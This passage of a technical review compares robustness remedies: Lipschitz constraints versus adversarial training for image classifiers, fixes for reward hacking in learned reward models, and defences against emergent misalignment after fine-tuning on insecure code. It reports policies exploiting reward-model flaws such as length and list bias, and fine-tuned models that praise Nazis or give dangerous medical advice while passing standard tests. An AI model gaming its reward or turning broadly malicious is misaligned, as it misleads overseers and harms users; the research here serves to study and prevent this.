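For a network, the product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on L. If each of 20 layers can double a distance, the bound is about a million, and a lead of 1 certifies the answer only against input changes of less than a millionth. Developers therefore design each layer to have a constant of at most 1. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, the constant is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Many designs use orthogonal matrices, which preserve every vector's length, so the bound stays close to L.

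Some methods impose a hard constraint by computing the weights from freely trained numbers with a formula that always gives a suitable matrix. Others penalise a large Lipschitz constant L during training, which is a soft constraint. This can still support a proof, because the developer can calculate a valid bound on L for the finished network.

Like the guarantees for monotonic models, the Lipschitz bound covers every input, but the certified distance depends on the lead at each input. If the leads are tiny, the certificates are valid but cover distances too small to be useful, so the training loss also has to reward a large lead. A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network both classifies correctly and certifies up to a stated distance.

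The constraint also excludes standard transformers. Brau and colleagues explain that standard attention layers, their main component, have no finite Lipschitz constant, and they know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Training on the worst nearby images

Adversarial training adds examples instead. For each training image, a program searches nearby for an altered version that the current network gets badly wrong, and the network then trains on that version with the original label. With δ for the change and ε for the largest change allowed, the goal is to

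minimise over f the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y) ].

Each altered image that changes the network's answer is a counterexample to the current function. The search only approximates the maximum loss, so the training loss can understate the true worst case. The search also covers only images close to the training images. Adversarial training therefore does not guarantee robustness, and researchers measure its success by attacking the trained network on test images. Earlier defences often seemed effective until someone developed a better attack.

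Many of these tests use the L∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single pixel value. Their results can't be compared with L2 results. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.74, twelve times the 36/255 common in work on certificates. But an L2 limit of 36/255 allows a change of that size to a single value, which an L∞ limit of 8/255 would forbid.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) gave early theoretical support for the idea that a model needs more training examples to keep its answers stable under small input changes than to be accurate. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues produced extra examples with image generators trained only on the original training set. Wang, Pang and colleagues used a better generator in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial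 Training* (2023). They reached 70.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks limited to an L∞ distance of 8/255, which was 4.6 points above the previous best.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) raised the figure to 74% with 300 million generated images, a result that Brau and colleagues still described as the best in 2026. The study's fitted trend levels off near 90%, and getting close to that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as were needed for the 74% network. More generated data and computing power alone are therefore unlikely to close the gap.

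### Proved and measured stability

No attack within the stated distance can push accuracy on the tested images below the certified accuracy. Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because a stronger attack might find more failures. The table shows leading results, and only rows with the same images, norm and distance are directly comparable. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes a constrained network of the same name.

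| Images | Norm and distance | Remedy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | Constraint, generated images | 41.8% | | Altstidl and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | Adversarial training, generated images | | 74% | Brau and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 36/255 | Constraint, generated images | 81.7% | | *LipNeXt* |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 108/255 | Constraint, generated images | 55.8% | | *LipNeXt* |
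| CIFAR-10 | L2, 128/255 | Adversarial training, generated images | | 84.9% | Wang and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L2, 36/255 | Constraint | 41.2% | | *LipNeXt* |
| ImageNet | L2, 1 | Constraint | 22.4% | | *LipNeXt* |

The fairest comparison is in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues, 2023), which trained constrained networks with the same generated images that Wang and colleagues had used. At the same L∞ distance, the constrained network reached 41.8% certified accuracy, while adversarial training reached 70.7% accuracy under attack. The constrained network classified only 54.8% of unaltered images correctly, so it would still have fallen short of 70.7% if every correct answer had been certified.

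The certificate misses some stable answers. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) tested one constrained CIFAR-10 network with both a certificate and an attack in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*. At an L2 distance of 36/255, certified accuracy was 78.1% and accuracy under attack was 82.3%, so the true figure lies between the two. At 108/255, the figures were 53.5% and 69.6%. Even 69.6% is well below the 84.9% that Wang and colleagues measured at a larger distance, which suggests that their adversarially trained network was more stable, unless a stronger attack breaks it.

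On ImageNet, researchers usually attack networks at an L∞ distance of 4/255, as in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026). For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, such a change can have an L2 length of about 6, over forty times the smaller distance in the table. Scores from these attacks therefore can't show whether the constrained networks are more or less robust. The loss of accuracy on unaltered photographs is clearer. The *LipNeXt* network certified at 36/255 has two billion weights and classifies 57.0% of them correctly on ImageNet, while D'Amour and colleagues' much smaller ordinary networks averaged 75.9%.

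Randomised smoothing can certify more images than a Lipschitz network. It classifies thousands of noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. In the comparison by Hu, Leino and colleagues, the best smoothed classifier reached a certified accuracy of 79.3% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 distance of 0.25, against 69.5% for their own Lipschitz network. But smoothing's guarantee is probabilistic, with a typical error rate of 0.1% per certificate, and smoothing is far slower than Lipschitz certification, which takes a single run of the network.

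A proof can also be wrong because of errors in the program that calculates it. Brau and colleagues describe an audit that found exploitable flaws in one well-known certifier. In one case, it certified 98.42% of test digits although attacks succeeded within the certified distance. One common method of calculating a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified distance too large. Hu, Leino and colleagues found that the public code for another constrained layer did not satisfy the layer's constraint.

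### Was capacity or data the bottleneck?

A constrained network may do badly because its model class lacks a good function or because the data don't identify one. The first problem is not severe in principle, because Brau and colleagues report proofs that suitable constrained networks with a single output can approximate any function that obeys the Lipschitz limit. But a network of practical size can still be too inflexible. Hu, Leino and colleagues argue that earlier constrained networks couldn't fully fit the CIFAR-10 training images.

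The starting network, which already used generated images, had a certified accuracy of 70.0% at an L2 distance of 36/255. Adding eight large layers raised this to 73.4%, and making the added layers and an existing one orthogonal raised it to 75.6%. A better supply of generated images raised it to 78.1%. With the changes made in this order, most of the gain seems to come from capacity.

Another of their tests shows how much that capacity depended on data. Trained only on real images, the enlarged network reached 69.2%, slightly less than the original network had achieved with generated images. Trained only on generated images, it reached 75.4%, and the 78.1% required three generated images for every real one. (They also discarded doubtful generated images using a classifier pretrained on 940 million outside photographs, but this added less than half a point on CIFAR-10.)

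Hu, Leino and colleagues think generated images help because they are easier on average. A constrained network uses much of its limited capacity on unusual images. Easier images may leave more capacity for learning a stable boundary, which would partly make up for the shortage. The team inferred this from how quickly networks fit the generated images, but did not test it separately.

The results of Altstidl and colleagues point more towards a shortage of data. With real images alone, one of their networks scored 39.7% with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting, and 37.4% without it. With generated images, the best version had no dropout. The extra restriction of dropout helped only when data were scarce, much as in the earlier calculation with linear regression.

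*LipNeXt* varied both size and data on CIFAR-10:

| Weights | Generated images? | Unaltered images | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 54.9% |
| 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

Without generated images, the larger network was better at the short distance but worse at the long one, and the paper reports that certified accuracy fell as the network grew further. Adding generated images to the training data of the 256-million-weight network raised its certified accuracy by 6.0 points at the short distance and 11.6 at the long one. Then doubling the network's size added another 2.5 and 0.9 points. For networks this large, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was limited more by the amount of data than by network size.

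On the much larger ImageNet, more capacity still helped without generated images. In tests on 400 of its classes, making the *LipNeXt* network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at an L2 distance of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Generated images also helped on ImageNet, raising an earlier constrained network's certified accuracy at a distance of 36/255 from 37.6% to 40.7%.

Prach and Lampert conclude that the amount of training data is the main factor in stable classification. They estimate, as cited by Brau and colleagues, that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five percentage points of certified accuracy. Generated images may not improve accuracy at that rate. Altstidl and colleagues found that going from one million to ten million generated images usually changed the result by less than a point. Their generator was trained on only 50,000 real photographs, so the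 additional images may have contained little new information.

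## Which remedy makes learned reward models harder to exploit?

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers of language models show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score. Developers then either train a language model, called the policy, to write answers that score highly, or generate n answers and keep the highest-scoring one, a method known as best-of-n.

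Unlike an ordinary classifier, a reward model is used to search for high-scoring answers, and the search also finds answers that score high by mistake, a problem called reward hacking. Constraints have worked against flaws that the developer could name, mainly the tendency to score long answers too highly. Adding training examples covers more kinds of flaw and worked slightly better than a constraint in one direct comparison, but neither remedy has eliminated reward hacking.

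### What comparisons leave open

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B for a prompt x is

P(A over B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A lead of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between scores, so adding the same number to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change it. This ambiguity is harmless when the policy chooses among answers to one prompt.

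The harmful ambiguity is about which features of an answer earn the score. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, point out that if 80% of the preferred answers are longer, a model can reach 80% accuracy by counting words. Real data are less extreme, but reward models aren't very accurate either. In one test set used by Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, people preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs, so always picking the longer answer would have been nearly as accurate as an ordinary reward model, which predicted 70.1% of the choices correctly.

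Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured the ambiguity directly. They pretrained five copies of a language model with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same comparisons of summaries. At the largest size, three billion weights, the 25 reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But given 16 summaries, two models with different pretraining seeds ranked different ones first more than half the time. Some of these cases may have been near ties, but the summary one model ranked first also got a clearly lower score from models with other pretraining seeds. Training a policy against one reward model increased the disagreement among the models.

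One response is to average several reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues tried this with groups of five, using a larger reward model as the judge. Summaries chosen by a single reward model beat those of the original policy 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an average of five models that shared their pretraining, and to 90% with five that were pretrained separately.

Averaging helps only where the models make different mistakes. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50% under three of the five reward models and under their average. Roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data were lists. Policies trained to summarise doubled the length of their summaries, and policies trained for factual accuracy left out numbers. As with networks that differ only in their seeds,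 agreement among the models was weak evidence that they were right. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) concludes from earlier work that ensembles slow reward hacking but don't prevent it.

### Separating length from quality

Chen and colleagues gave their reward model two output heads, one for a quality score q and one for a length score l. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the training loss is

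L = −log σ( q(y⁺) + l(y⁺) − q(y⁻) − l(y⁻) )
 + λ₁ · Σ over y⁺ and y⁻ of [ |ρ(q, length)| − ρ(l, length) ]
 + λ₂ · |w_q · w_l|.

The first line requires the two scores together to predict people's choices. In the second, ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers, so the loss falls when l correlates with length and q does not. The third line pushes the heads' weights, w_q and w_l, towards a right angle so that the heads draw on different features. Setting w_q to zero would satisfy both penalties, so the method normalises the weights. After training, the developer discards the length head and uses only q.

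This soft constraint lowered accuracy only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.2%, while the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01. GPT-4 and a group of eight students both rated policies trained on q above policies trained on an ordinary reward model when their responses were of similar length. Subtracting a length penalty while training the policy helped less.

Some of the bias toward longer answers remained even with a correlation near zero. The model's choice matched people's 82.4% of the time when they had preferred the longer answer, but only 45.4% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one, which was up from 39.3% for the ordinary model but still below chance. These figures imply that it picked the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model and 66% for people. One likely reason some bias remained is that the penalty measures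 correlation across answers to different prompts, whereas the policy is rewarded for whatever raises the score on a single prompt.

### Making the score independent of a named attribute

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use a penalty that works for any attribute the developer can label. They sort answers into bins, by length for instance, and penalise differences between the bins' full score distributions, which catches patterns that a correlation would miss. A second version compares the bins separately for preferred and rejected answers, so that it doesn't penalise an attribute merely for being more common in good answers.

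In one test, Wang and colleagues put the phrase "Yes, you are right." in front of the preferred answer in 80% of examples and the rejected one in the other 20%. A policy trained on an ordinary reward model then used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 92.7% of prompts. The first version of the penalty reduced this to 62.6% and the second to 19.8%. But the user's suggestion in these prompts was always correct, so the test doesn't show whether the penalty stops a model from agreeing with false claims.

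The second version did not always work better. In film reviews where every positive example was tied to music, it cut a measure of bias from 13.5 to 2.9, but accuracy on reviews that mentioned music fell from 74.0% to 55.7%. The first version reduced bias only to 9.5 but raised accuracy to 88.4%. On restaurant reviews, the second version improved both measures.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that equal score distributions are necessary but not sufficient for a score to ignore an attribute. Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to long answers on cooking questions and to short answers on maths questions. If both topics are equally common at every length, long and short answers have the same distribution of scores and the penalty is zero, but a policy can still raise its score on every question by changing the length of its answer.

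### Limiting what the model can encode

*InfoRM* (2024) introduced an information bottleneck for reward models, and Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) developed it further in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. The reward model turns each answer into a short list of numbers with random noise added, and computes the score from that list alone. Training applies a larger penalty when the list carries more information about the answer, so the model should keep only what helps predict people's choices, without the developer having to name an attribute.

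Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 compare policies trained with different reward models. On harmlessness prompts, using a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion weights, the policy trained with the bottleneck won 69.7% of comparisons against one trained with an ordinary reward model and lost 5.9%. When the ordinary model's policy also had a KL penalty, a standard way to discourage it from moving away from the original language model, the bottleneck policy won 29.7% and lost 37.8%. On helpfulness, the bottleneck policy won clearly with or without the KL penalty on its opponent. It also won more often than it lost against a policy trained with an average of several reward models.

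The bottleneck removes information that doesn't help predict the choices, so it can keep length, which does. If length and correctness fitted the comparisons equally well, the penalty would favour whichever took less information to encode, which would probably be length because it is a single number.

### Borrowing answers from other prompts

Liu and colleagues add examples instead. They shuffle the dataset so that each prompt also receives answers written for two other prompts, and they label the new pairs by rule rather than by hand. An answer written for the prompt beats one written for a different prompt, even if people had rejected it in the original pair. Two answers written for other prompts count as a tie. This yields 14 new pairs for each original one. To save computation, they take a random half of the new pairs and keep only those that an ordinary reward model gets substantially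 wrong, which expands their 700,000 comparisons to 2.4 million.

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) use a language model to generate new answers. Their method, Crome, has the model identify which qualities matter for a prompt, such as accuracy or relevance. The model then rewrites an answer to make one of these qualities better or worse while changing as little else as possible, and Crome labels the better version as preferred. Crome also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie.

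In this example, the prompt is "Why does bread rise?" and people preferred answer A, which is long and correct, to answer B, which is short and wrong. Answers C (long) and D (short) come from a question about passports. For each answer, t is 1 if it is on topic, c is 1 if it is correct and ℓ is 1 if it is long; otherwise each is 0. The table gives the scores of both answers in each pair under five scoring rules.

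| Pair and its label | ℓ | t + ℓ | t(1 + ℓ) | t(1 + c + ℓ) | t(1 + c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: A beats B | 1, 0 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 3, 1 | 2, 1 |
| A beats C | 1, 1: fails | 2, 1 | 2, 0 | 3, 0 | 2, 0 |
| B beats C | 0, 1: fails | 1, 1: fails | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| C ties with D | 1, 0: fails | 1, 0: fails | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A beats A with an error added | 1, 1: fails | 2, 2: fails | 2, 2: fails | 3, 2 | 2, 1 |
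| A ties with B after correction | 1, 0: fails | 2, 1: fails | 2, 1: fails | 3, 2: fails | 2, 2 |

All five rules fit the original comparison. The borrowed answers in the next three rows eliminate the first two rules, but not the rule that checks the topic first and then rewards length. Adding an error to A without changing its length eliminates that one. The rule that rewards both correctness and length fits every row except the last, where two equally good answers differ in length.

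Pairs like the one in the last row are hard to make, because a rewritten answer may not be exactly as good as the one it should match. Srivastava and colleagues tested a variant of Crome that uses such pairs, and it did best on reWordBench, a benchmark that paraphrases answers or adds irrelevant text. The main version, which takes its ties only from unrelated questions, did best on RewardBench, a general test of whether reward models rank answers correctly.

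The fifth row also depends on the edit adding the error and changing nothing else. If the language model also shortens A, the rule t(1 + ℓ) gives scores of 2 and 1, so the pair doesn't rule it out. Srivastava and colleagues expect such side effects and put the edited pairs under unrelated questions partly to counter them. But under an unrelated question, t is 0 for both answers, so this rule gives the required tie.

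A trained network won't necessarily learn the most problematic rule that fits its training data. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, adding only borrowed answers to the training data reduced the average length of the policy's answers from 2,416 to 1,723 characters.

### Constraint and augmentation on the same test

That experiment also included Chen and colleagues' two-headed model, so it directly compares a constraint with added examples. Liu and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best and worst of five answers, and trained a policy on those choices. They compared the policy's answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2, which also reports a win rate adjusted for length, and scored its conversations on MT-Bench.

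| Reward model | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Average characters | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.1% | 33.5% | 2,416 | 7.27 |
| Two heads | 37.1% | 48.3% | 1,559 | 8.39 |
| Borrowed answers | 43.3% | 52.5% | 1,723 | 8.31 |
| Borrowed answers, no ties | 43.2% | 51.7% | 1,722 | 8.44 |

Borrowed answers led by about four points on the adjusted win rate, while the two-headed model was marginally ahead on MT-Bench. Liu and colleagues were testing their own method, which usually calls for caution, but their team included the two-headed model's lead author, so a careless baseline is less likely. The tied pairs made almost no difference. The two-headed model's low unadjusted win rate reflects the judge as much as the policy, since AI judges also tend to favour long answers.

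Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with borrowed answers on RewardBench. These are the accuracies for models built on Gemma-2-9B that compare two answers directly:

| Reward model | Average | Easy chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| Borrowed answers | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

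This partly replicates Liu and colleagues, who used a different training set and reported that the average rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Across six combinations of base model and reward model type, borrowed answers always improved the average and the hard chat score. They improved safety in four combinations and reduced it in two. Crome had a higher average than borrowed answers in all six, but a lower hard chat score in three.

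Some of Crome's advantage probably comes from the language model that writes the edits. Crome led the method that uses borrowed answers by 5.3 points on average with Gemini 2.0 Flash, but by only about half as much, 2.6 points, with Gemma-3-27B, a weaker model. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as a sign that Crome does more than pass on the larger model's knowledge, which is reasonable.

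Crome also kept its advantage when the reward models had more answers to choose from. When each model picked from 32 answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice in 45.5% of cases and the borrowed-answer model's choice in 22.0%, with ties in the rest. The ratio was about the same with four answers. These tests did not include the two-headed model or the bottleneck.

### Flaws that nobody foresaw

A two-headed model trained to separate length from quality does not stop a reward model from favouring lists. Wang and colleagues' penalty covers more attributes, but only those that someone has named and labelled. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) also starts from a named attribute. It equalises expected rewards across about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ in demographic details. Each pair is labelled for whether those details should affect a correct answer, because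 a patient's age, for example, matters for some questions but not others.

Training a reward model with answers borrowed from other prompts can expose a flaw that nobody has identified, provided the flaw doesn't depend on the prompt. Liu and colleagues planted such a flaw by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred answers. A reward model trained with borrowed answers was much less likely than an ordinary one to pick answers with this opening. A preference for answers that agree with the user is harder to expose, because an answer to someone else's question neither agrees nor disagrees with what this user believes.

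Crome doesn't require the developer to list the misleading attributes, but it does require a language model to list the real qualities. If the language model leaves out a quality, no edited pair will train the reward model to value it. Joshi and He found a similar problem with features that human editors left unchanged. If the language model wrongly lists a confident tone as a quality, the added pairs will train the reward model to favor confidence.

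The bottleneck offers a way to detect unfamiliar exploits. Miao and colleagues found that hacked answers lay far from ordinary ones in the compressed representation, and they penalised that distance while training the policy. With this penalty, the bottleneck won more often than it lost against the ordinary model with a KL penalty, even on the harmlessness prompts where it had lost before. But GPT-4 had identified the hacked answers by looking for common patterns, so the evidence is weaker for new kinds of exploit. The penalty might also discourage unusually good answers, if they too lie far from ordinary ones.

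Chen and colleagues mention a more direct approach, which is to keep asking people to compare the current policy's answers and to retrain the reward model on their choices. Nobody has to predict the flaw, because the policy's exploits become the counterexamples. This takes a lot of human labour, and it works only if people recognise the exploit. If they also prefer the longer answer, each new round of comparisons will support the wrong rule.

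## Which remedy controls what a language model learns from fine-tuning?

Developers often adapt a trained language model to a new task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. The dataset contains examples of how to answer one kind of request, but training on them can also change how the model answers other requests.

Betley and colleagues (2025) reported an extreme case in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned language models on ordinary coding requests paired with code containing hidden security flaws. The models then behaved badly on questions unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) puts the reported rate at about 20% of responses for OpenAI's GPT-4o and about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. Wang, Dupre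 la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also found the effect under other conditions, including reinforcement learning.

In the main direct comparison of remedies, adding a small amount of selected ordinary data prevented most of this behaviour with the fewest side effects. Some constraints on training worked about as well but also stopped the model from learning things the developer wanted. Later work found that models treated in these ways can pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a question resembles the harmful training data.

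### A narrow lesson and a broad one

A model fine-tuned on the insecure code could learn at least two lessons. The narrow lesson is to write insecure code when someone asks for code, and the broad one is to be malicious whatever the request. The model would do equally well on held-out coding requests from the same source after learning either lesson, so the fine-tuning is underspecified. A stress test with unrelated questions shows which lesson the model learned.

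Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that models learn general misalignment more easily than narrow misalignment. According to the summary of their argument in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026), general misalignment takes a smaller change to the model's weights and is more stable.

A toy model shows how this could work. Suppose fine-tuning changes the model's tendency to give a harmful answer by

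w_g · g + w_c · c,

where g is 1 for every request, and c is 0.2 for coding requests and 0 for all others. The training data require a total change of 1 on coding requests. The narrow lesson needs the weights (0, 5), while the broad lesson needs only (1, 0). The solution with the smallest sum of squares is about (0.96, 0.19), so requests unrelated to code receive 96% of the change.

Both remedies fix the toy model. Adding one training example, a harmless answer to an unrelated request, forces w_g to be 0, so w_c has to be 5. Constraining w_g to 0 gives the same result.

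Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for narrower solutions by varying the learning schedule without changing the data. They found no strong runs that fitted the training data equally well and were better aligned on other questions. This agrees with Soligo and colleagues, although failing to find such a solution does not prove that none exists.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that stopping training early avoided emergent misalignment completely in most cases, while keeping over 90% of the performance on the training task. Early stopping did not work for bad medical advice, where the misalignment appeared early and the model could not learn the task without becoming misaligned.

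The effect is also less consistent than the first reports suggested. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein in which only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned consistently across random seeds. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely an artefact of response length. Comparisons of remedies based on one run per method therefore need some caution.

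### Penalties and steering

Kaczér and colleagues consider a company that lets customers fine-tune its model. The company wants to prevent broad misalignment whatever data customers supply, without stopping the model from learning their tasks. The researchers tested several changes to the training method, along with changes to the data.

One is the KL penalty, which developers also use when they train a policy against a reward model. If θ stands for the weights in training and θ₀ for the original weights, the loss is

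L(θ) = E(θ) + λ · D_KL(θ, θ₀),

where E is the ordinary training loss and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. Kaczér and colleagues computed it on the fine-tuning data. If training makes the model certain of an answer that it used to give with probability q, the divergence is ln(1/q). That is 0.7 when q is 50% and 6.9 when q is 0.1%. The penalty depends only on how unlikely the answer used to be, so a harmful answer and a useful new skill can cost the same.

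The feature-distance penalty, called LDIFS, compares the networks' activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next) rather than their predictions. It is the squared distance between the new and original activations at every fifth layer.

Preventive steering, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, works differently. The developer asks the original model the same questions under two instructions, one to be evil and one to be helpful. The average activations under the first instruction minus those under the second give an "evil" direction e. During training, the program adds this direction to the activations h at a chosen layer:

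h̃ = h + α · e.

Because the added vector already makes the model behave badly, training pushes the weights less in that direction, and may even push them away from it to compensate. The developer removes the vector after training. If fitting the data requires a shift of 1 along e and the vector supplies it, the weights don't need to shift, so no shift remains after the vector is removed.

None of these methods removes the broadly misaligned functions from the model class.

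### Choosing data that the broad lesson fits badly

The other approach, which Kaczér and colleagues call interleaving, mixes ordinary questions and good answers into the customer's dataset. Even a random sample of such data contradicts the broad lesson, but some examples contradict it more strongly.

To find these, they compare an aligned model with several models that they have deliberately misaligned. For an answer a of T tokens (words or pieces of words) to a question q, a model's loss is

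L(q, a) = −(1/T) · log P(a | q).

This is the logarithm of the model's perplexity on the answer, and it is high when the model finds the answer unlikely. The score of an example is the relative gap

s = (L_mis − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε),

where L_mis is the average loss of the misaligned models and ε is a small number that keeps very low values of L_aligned from dominating the ranking. Ignoring ε, an answer with a loss of 1.0 under the aligned model and 1.5 under the misaligned ones scores 0.5. An answer with losses of 1.0 and 1.05 scores only 0.05, because both kinds of model find it about equally likely.

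The highest-scoring examples are counterexamples to the broad lesson. The idea resembles DivDis, which looks for inputs where several classifiers disagree, except that the examples here are already labeled.

Many of the top examples were refusals, because misaligned models often fail to refuse harmful requests. Training on these refusals made answers to general questions less coherent, so Kaczér and colleagues removed answers with words such as "sorry" or "cannot" near the beginning.

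This method needs models that have been misaligned on purpose, but the company doesn't have to know what the customer's data will contain. In each test, the misaligned models had been trained on different kinds of bad answers from those in the dataset being scored. Scoring is also much faster than repeated fine-tuning. By the paper's estimate, scoring 10,000 candidates with a model of seven billion weights takes about 0.7 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 80 hours for 100 fine-tuning runs.

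### How the methods compared

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights on four datasets of subtly harmful answers (insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice). They then asked the models general questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge the responses. They also asked held-out questions from the same field as the training data, where harmful answers count as a success because they show that the remedy did not stop the model from learning what it was trained on.

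The table averages their scores for the smaller model over the four datasets. The last two rows are for 5% of added data.

| Method | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, trained field |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Feature-distance penalty | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
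| Random ordinary data | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Selected ordinary data | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

Selected data reduced broad misalignment by 94.3% on average, and preventive steering reduced it by 96.6%. Each score comes from a single run, so this difference is too small to matter. The two remedies differ more clearly in how well the model learned the narrow task (last column). The model trained with selected data learned it fully, while steering and the KL penalty suppressed much of it. Steering left far fewer incoherent answers.

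The feature-distance penalty had almost no effect at any of the five strengths tested. It didn't reduce narrow learning either, so it was probably too weak to restrict the model at all. The result therefore doesn't rule out that a stronger penalty would work.

The advantage of selected data over random data is less certain than it appears in the table. Without the filter for refusals, selected data did no better than random data at this amount, with 2.3% of general answers misaligned. In the larger model, the share of misaligned general answers was 5.2% with random data, 4.5% with selected and filtered data, and 30.3% without a remedy. Selection mattered more for coherence. When the added data equaled 20% of the customer's dataset, about 30% of the smaller model's general answers were incoherent with random data, compared with 13% with selected data.

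Having the original model write the answers to randomly chosen questions also kept the fine-tuned model coherent. In the larger model, this method worked about as well as selection against broad misalignment, left fewer incoherent answers, and didn't require any misaligned models.

The larger model also needed more data. Adding 5% of selected data reduced broad misalignment by about 87% on average, compared with 98% for steering. Adding 50% reduced it to 0.3% of answers, and the model still learned the narrow task.

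### Tasks that require a large change

Kaczér and colleagues tested whether remedies for broad misalignment also prevent ordinary learning, using arithmetic problems in which the symbols had new meanings. In one version, "+" meant multiply and "×" meant add, so "4 + 2" was 8. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model solved 30% of these problems. With the KL penalty it solved none, while selected data and steering did not lower its score. Two other versions gave similar results.

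The penalty did not interfere with a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The original model got no exact matches. Fine-tuning raised the exact-match rate to 41.6%, or 44.6% with the KL penalty. One possible reason the penalty interfered with the arithmetic but not with this task is that the Faroese answers can be copied from the accompanying text, whereas the arithmetic requires answers that contradict what the model already knows. Kaczér and colleagues leave open how often the penalty would interfere with real tasks.

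Steering during reinforcement learning reduced accuracy. A Qwen2.5 model with three billion weights improved from 66.33% to 90.66% on school mathematics problems after ordinary reinforcement learning. With steering during training, it reached only 66% at the lowest strength and 38% at the strength used in the main experiments. Unlike in supervised fine-tuning, where the data supply the answers, the model has to produce good answers before training can reward them, and it rarely did so with the evil vector added. Mixing in random ordinary data did no harm, and accuracy reached 91.3% with 5% added. These figures are averages of three runs on 100 test problems, so the small differences between the better methods mean little.

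Developers who control the fine-tuning data can also change the harmful examples themselves. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) notes that deleting such examples has had mixed results. In one study it cites, for six of seven behaviours, removing the documents that seemed most responsible did no better than removing random ones. The paper proposes keeping the prompts and correcting the answers. A corrected answer is a counterexample to both lessons, so this suits a developer who doesn't want the narrow behaviour either.

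### Removing a direction during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, more strictly constrains what the model can use while it learns. The developer looks for directions in the network's activations that represent the unwanted concept. Principal component analysis can supply candidates by finding the directions along which activations vary most. So can a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Someone then has to judge which candidates correspond to the concept.

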